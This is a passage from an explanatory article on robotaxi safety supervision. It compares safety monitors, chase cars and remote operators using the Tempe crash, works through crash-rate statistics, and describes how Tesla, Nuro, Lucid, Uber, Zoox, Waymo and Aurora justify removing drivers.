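Riders' videos soon showed another car following the robotaxis. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* inferred that the monitors had moved into it, while an observer quoted by BGR thought Tesla was using it for validation. Neither Musk nor Tesla had publicly explained the car's purpose. If the people in it were only recording the robotaxi's behaviour, they offered no protection during the ride, and even if they could stop the robotaxi, they were supervising it from a worse position than a monitor inside.

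By August 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin seemed to be running without safety monitors. In *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, Bonk (2026) reports that a crowdsourced tracker had logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor. If those rides were typical, the share of rides with a monitor was below about 2%, by the rule of three. But riders can report only who is in the car, and Bonk also says that some rides that looked unsupervised had remote human drivers.

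Tesla's next step, the purpose-built Cybercab, removes the option of a safety driver. BGR contrasts it with the Model Y, which has a steering wheel and the other usual controls. Tesla extended Cybercab rides to Dallas in November 2026, the second city after Austin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla's Robotaxis* (2026).

A monitor in the passenger seat does not meet California's definition of a test driver, so Tesla could not have used its original Austin arrangement in the state under a drivered testing permit. In 2026, the developer Nuro obtained a California permit that Tesla had not applied for, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*.

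### Crash rates from a fast-growing fleet

On 3 September 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The fleet had therefore driven more unmonitored miles in about six weeks than in the previous six months.

This growth makes crash rates depend heavily on the date of the mileage figure used. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, so anyone who calculates a rate for Tesla has to estimate the miles between its announcements. If the fleet had had five crashes by mid-August, to use an invented number, dividing by the July mileage would give 13 crashes per million miles, while dividing by the September mileage would give five. News sites that publish such rates should say which mileage they used and how they estimated the miles between announcements.

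They would also have to separate miles driven with a monitor from miles driven without one. In early 2026 Tesla ran both kinds of ride in the same city, and it could give the cars without monitors easier streets or better weather. A lower crash rate for those cars would then be weak evidence of the monitors' effect on safety.

A million miles is enough for a rough estimate of ordinary crashes. Supervised cars in San Francisco crashed 15.7 times per million miles in Chen and Shladover's analysis. If a fleet had 16 crashes in a million miles, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9 and 26. That range would distinguish it from Cruise's driverless cars, which had about 60 per million, but not from a fleet that crashed 40% less often or 60% more often. For deaths, a million miles says almost nothing:

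3 ÷ 1 million = 300 deaths per 100 million miles

A fleet with a perfect record over that distance could still be more than 200 times as deadly as average US driving.

To show that the monitors had become unnecessary, Tesla would also have to publish how often they intervened and what its cars would have done otherwise.

### What a person can do from each position

A takeover has the same steps wherever the supervisor sits, but the supervisor's position affects how long each step takes and which actions are possible.

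The Tempe crash provides a common test. When Uber's car reached the straight at 44 mph, 243 feet from Elaine Herzberg, a supervisor had about 2.7 seconds to make it brake hard. The response times in this table are assumptions, built on the 1.5 seconds used earlier for an alert driver:

| Position | View | Control | Time to start braking | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | The road and the mirrors | Wheel and pedals | 1.5 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
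| Passenger seat | Almost the same road view | Stop button | 1.5 seconds | 1.2 seconds, if the button brakes hard |
| Following car | Partly blocked by the test car | Stop command by radio | 2.0 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Remote, watching one car continuously | What the cameras transmit | Remote braking | 1.8 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Remote, waiting for the car to ask | The same, once connected | Depends on the system | Only after a request | None |

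A driver has a foot near the brake and can also steer. A passenger with a stop button may press it just as quickly, but then depends on how the car stops. Suppose that the button triggers a comfortable stop at 0.3 g, which makes sense if the designers expected monitors to use it for confused passengers and blocked roads:

distance to stop = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 9.66) ≈ 215 feet

Only 28 feet would remain for the monitor to react, a distance the car covers in 0.4 seconds. If the monitor had pressed the button after 1.5 seconds, the car would have reached Herzberg at about 25 mph. The strength of the braking therefore matters as much as the monitor's alertness. But if the button always brakes hard, a false alarm could injure a passenger or cause a rear-end crash.

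A supervisor in a following car sees the back of the robotaxi and has to judge from its brake lights whether it is responding. At a two-second gap, the following car would have been about 370 feet from Herzberg when the robotaxi was 243 feet away, and the robotaxi could have hidden a person directly in front of it. The extra half-second in the table allows for watching the brake lights and sending the command. The driver of the following car must also attend to their own driving, so serious supervision would need a second person in that car.

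A remote operator loses time while the video travels to the operator and the command travels back. The table assumes a combined delay of 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 44 mph covers 19 feet. A bigger problem is that the operator may not be watching the car. Someone who divides their attention equally between three cars watches each one only a third of the time, and someone who waits for a request watches none of them. Uber's car in Tempe first sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, which is shorter than the assumed delay. A remote assistant who waits for requests can help a car that is stuck, but not one that fails to detect its own mistake in time.

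A remote operator cannot feel the car brake or swerve, and a fault in the cameras or the connection can disable both the car and its supervisor at once. However, a developer can rotate remote staff every half-hour and easily test their responses by inserting recorded hazards into the video, as long as this never hides the real road. Neither measure is practical with a driver in the car on a long route.

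All these supervisors have to decide whether the car is about to act by itself. Moving them to a different seat does not make that decision easier, and a monitor with few controls may wait longer to use them. Adding people in several positions helps less than it seems to if each relaxes because the others are watching, as monitors did in the laboratory.

### Why Nuro, Lucid and Uber emptied the driver's seat

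Uber no longer develops its own automated driving system and instead offers other companies' cars through its app. One of its main projects combines Nuro's software with the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV. On 24 November 2026, Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced that they had begun driverless tests on public roads in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale.

Before driverless testing began, the Lucid Gravity robotaxis carried a supervisor in the driver's seat on every public-road test, according to Kothari (2026), in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. Supervised tests began in December 2025, and the California DMV granted the driverless permit in May 2026, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026). Electrek reported that the permit covers two counties at up to 45 mph, day or night.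 Those limits include the speed and time of day of the Tempe crash.

The decision rests on public-road driving, large-scale simulation, and closed-course trials in Las Vegas, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). On the closed course, the cars drove with nobody on board through situations such as pedestrians crossing and other vehicles failing to yield. Nuro had planned to use the same three methods from the start. In their July 2025 announcement, carried in Automotive World's *Lucid, Nuro, and Uber partner on next-generation autonomous robotaxi program*, the companies promised a safety case covering "dozens of categories".

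The empty-car trials are valuable because they show what happens when no safety driver corrects the car's mistakes. Nuro can stage a crossing like the one in Tempe hundreds of times with a dummy, varying the speed, the lighting and the object the dummy is pushing. But its engineers choose the situations, so the trials are less likely to reveal hazards they did not think of. Supervised driving on public roads is meant to uncover those hazards, and the safety drivers' takeovers are the clearest record of the ones it finds.

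None of these accounts gives the number of takeovers in the Gravity, the reasons for them, or what the car would have done without the driver. Nuro may well have used this information internally. Its safety page describes metrics for individual software modules, the whole system and driving on public roads, all of which must meet the company's goals before launch. Nuro also advertises its automated miles without an at-fault incident. If that total includes supervised miles, Nuro is crediting its software with avoiding crashes that safety drivers prevented.

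California's public records do not fill the gap, because most of the Gravity's supervised testing appears to fall between two sets of reports. The last annual disengagement reports ended in November 2025, just before that testing began, and the new reports on system failures started in late August 2026. The disengagement figures that Consumer Watchdog used to criticise the project must therefore come almost entirely from Nuro's earlier test vehicles.

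The supervised record has another limitation. The driverless Gravitys have upgraded hardware and software that the supervised cars lacked, according to both Kothari and Infobae. New hardware may produce different sensor data, and new software may fail where the old version did not, although upgrades normally make a car better and Nuro can check new software by replaying old sensor recordings through it. Nuro would have a stronger argument if it could state how many supervised miles the upgraded version had driven. A fleet of 100 cars would reach California's new minimum of 50,000 miles if each car drove only 500.

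### Takeovers as evidence for removing the driver

A developer that is about to remove the safety driver needs to know how often the car would hit something by itself. Supervised testing can answer this directly:

contacts without a driver = contacts that happened + contacts that takeovers prevented − contacts that drivers caused

In Waymo's Phoenix study, the supervised cars had 19 contacts in about 6 million miles, compared with 46 in simulations without the drivers' takeovers. Removing the drivers would therefore have raised contacts from about 3 to about 8 per million miles. Most would have been minor, but the estimate gives managers and regulators a specific figure for the added risk.

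This estimate remains valid when drivers are inattentive, although the testing is more dangerous. The company can see on the road what happens after an error the driver misses, and can simulate what would have happened after one the driver catches. It can therefore use takeover records to judge its software even when it does not know how reliable its drivers are. It still needs a realistic simulator, and enough miles with the same version of the software to include rare but serious events.

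Uber's guidance for its partners (2025) recommends that developers move through phases, in which they map the area, test with a safety driver, run a driverless pilot in a controlled setting, and then hold a limited launch. It also recommends setting criteria for entering each phase. The appendix on becoming driverless suggests measures such as collisions, near misses, hard braking, and obedience to traffic law, but does not mention takeovers. The section on fleet operations and maintenance includes "safety critical interventions" in what operations staff report to engineers.

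The appendix does not mention takeovers, but Uber's partners may still consider them, since a developer could use takeovers to find near misses. However, a near-miss count can be low because safety drivers acted early. If a driver brakes when a pedestrian is still 200 feet away, the car never comes close to the pedestrian, and the event is not counted unless the developer simulates what would have happened without the braking.

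The guidance covers safety drivers much better than Uber did in 2018. Its examples include a ban on hand-held devices, regular breaks, continuous evaluation of drivers, cameras with real-time alerts, and a guarantee that the driver can regain control at any time. It cites the AVSC guideline and J3018. However, the examples show what developers have submitted and are not requirements. They include expected response times for remote assistance, but not for the person in the driver's seat.

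Uber also relies on its partners for evidence. It says it assesses the credibility of a partner's submission "without verifying assumptions and artifacts" behind it, and that it does not review all the test results. Partners must certify that their vehicles are safe enough for public roads. This is reasonable in one respect, because Nuro knows its software far better than Uber does. But passengers who see Uber's name on the app may assume the company has checked more than it has.

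### Developers that rely less on supervised miles

Zoox, which Amazon owns, could not test its robotaxi with a safety driver in the usual way because the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. "We had to go with a more analytical simulation, data-based approach", its vice president Qi Hommes said in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). The article contrasts this approach with Waymo's millions of supervised miles. Zoox explains in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) that its main measure is the estimated number of miles per potential collision, injury or death. It updates its safety case before every safety-relevant change to the software, hardware or operations, and confirms that the combined risk still meets its targets.

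This measure suits the decision better than miles per disengagement because it estimates harm instead of counting takeovers, but it depends heavily on the simulator. Supervised driving can reveal situations that the simulator's designers left out, and Zoox seems to have done some. According to Consumer Watchdog, Zoox reported 1,213,646 miles and 20 disengagements in California for 2025. If these miles were supervised, they were presumably driven in ordinary cars fitted with Zoox's system, which have driver controls that the robotaxi lacks. A takeover in one of those cars can expose a software mistake but is weaker evidence of how the robotaxi brakes and steers.

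Waymo uses twelve acceptance criteria to judge whether a system is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes these as predictions made before deployment, which the company then compares with crash data from the road. Outsiders can partly check this comparison, but only after the safety drivers have been removed. Crashes during supervised testing, combined with simulated takeovers, could allow a similar check earlier.

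Aurora, the truck developer, also bases its driverless operations on a safety case, which it describes in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). Unlike California's definition, which covers only the automated system, Aurora's framework also applies to trucks that are still in development and have an operator on board, according to *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*. A safety case for those trucks has to include an argument about the operator. Aurora can then ask which other measures will replace each of the operator's tasks when it removes the operator.

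Developers need that argument more than once because they remove safety drivers one place at a time. Nuro and Uber still had operators at the wheel in Houston when they began driverless tests in California. Dnistran reports in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* that Aurora and Kodiak obtained the state's first permits for automated heavy trucks in August 2026, and that both must keep a safety driver behind the wheel there. The rules also bar test trucks from roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless those roads are on a direct route between destinations. These drivers will therefore supervise mostly at higher speeds, where a loaded truck needs much more room to stop than Uber's car did in Tempe.
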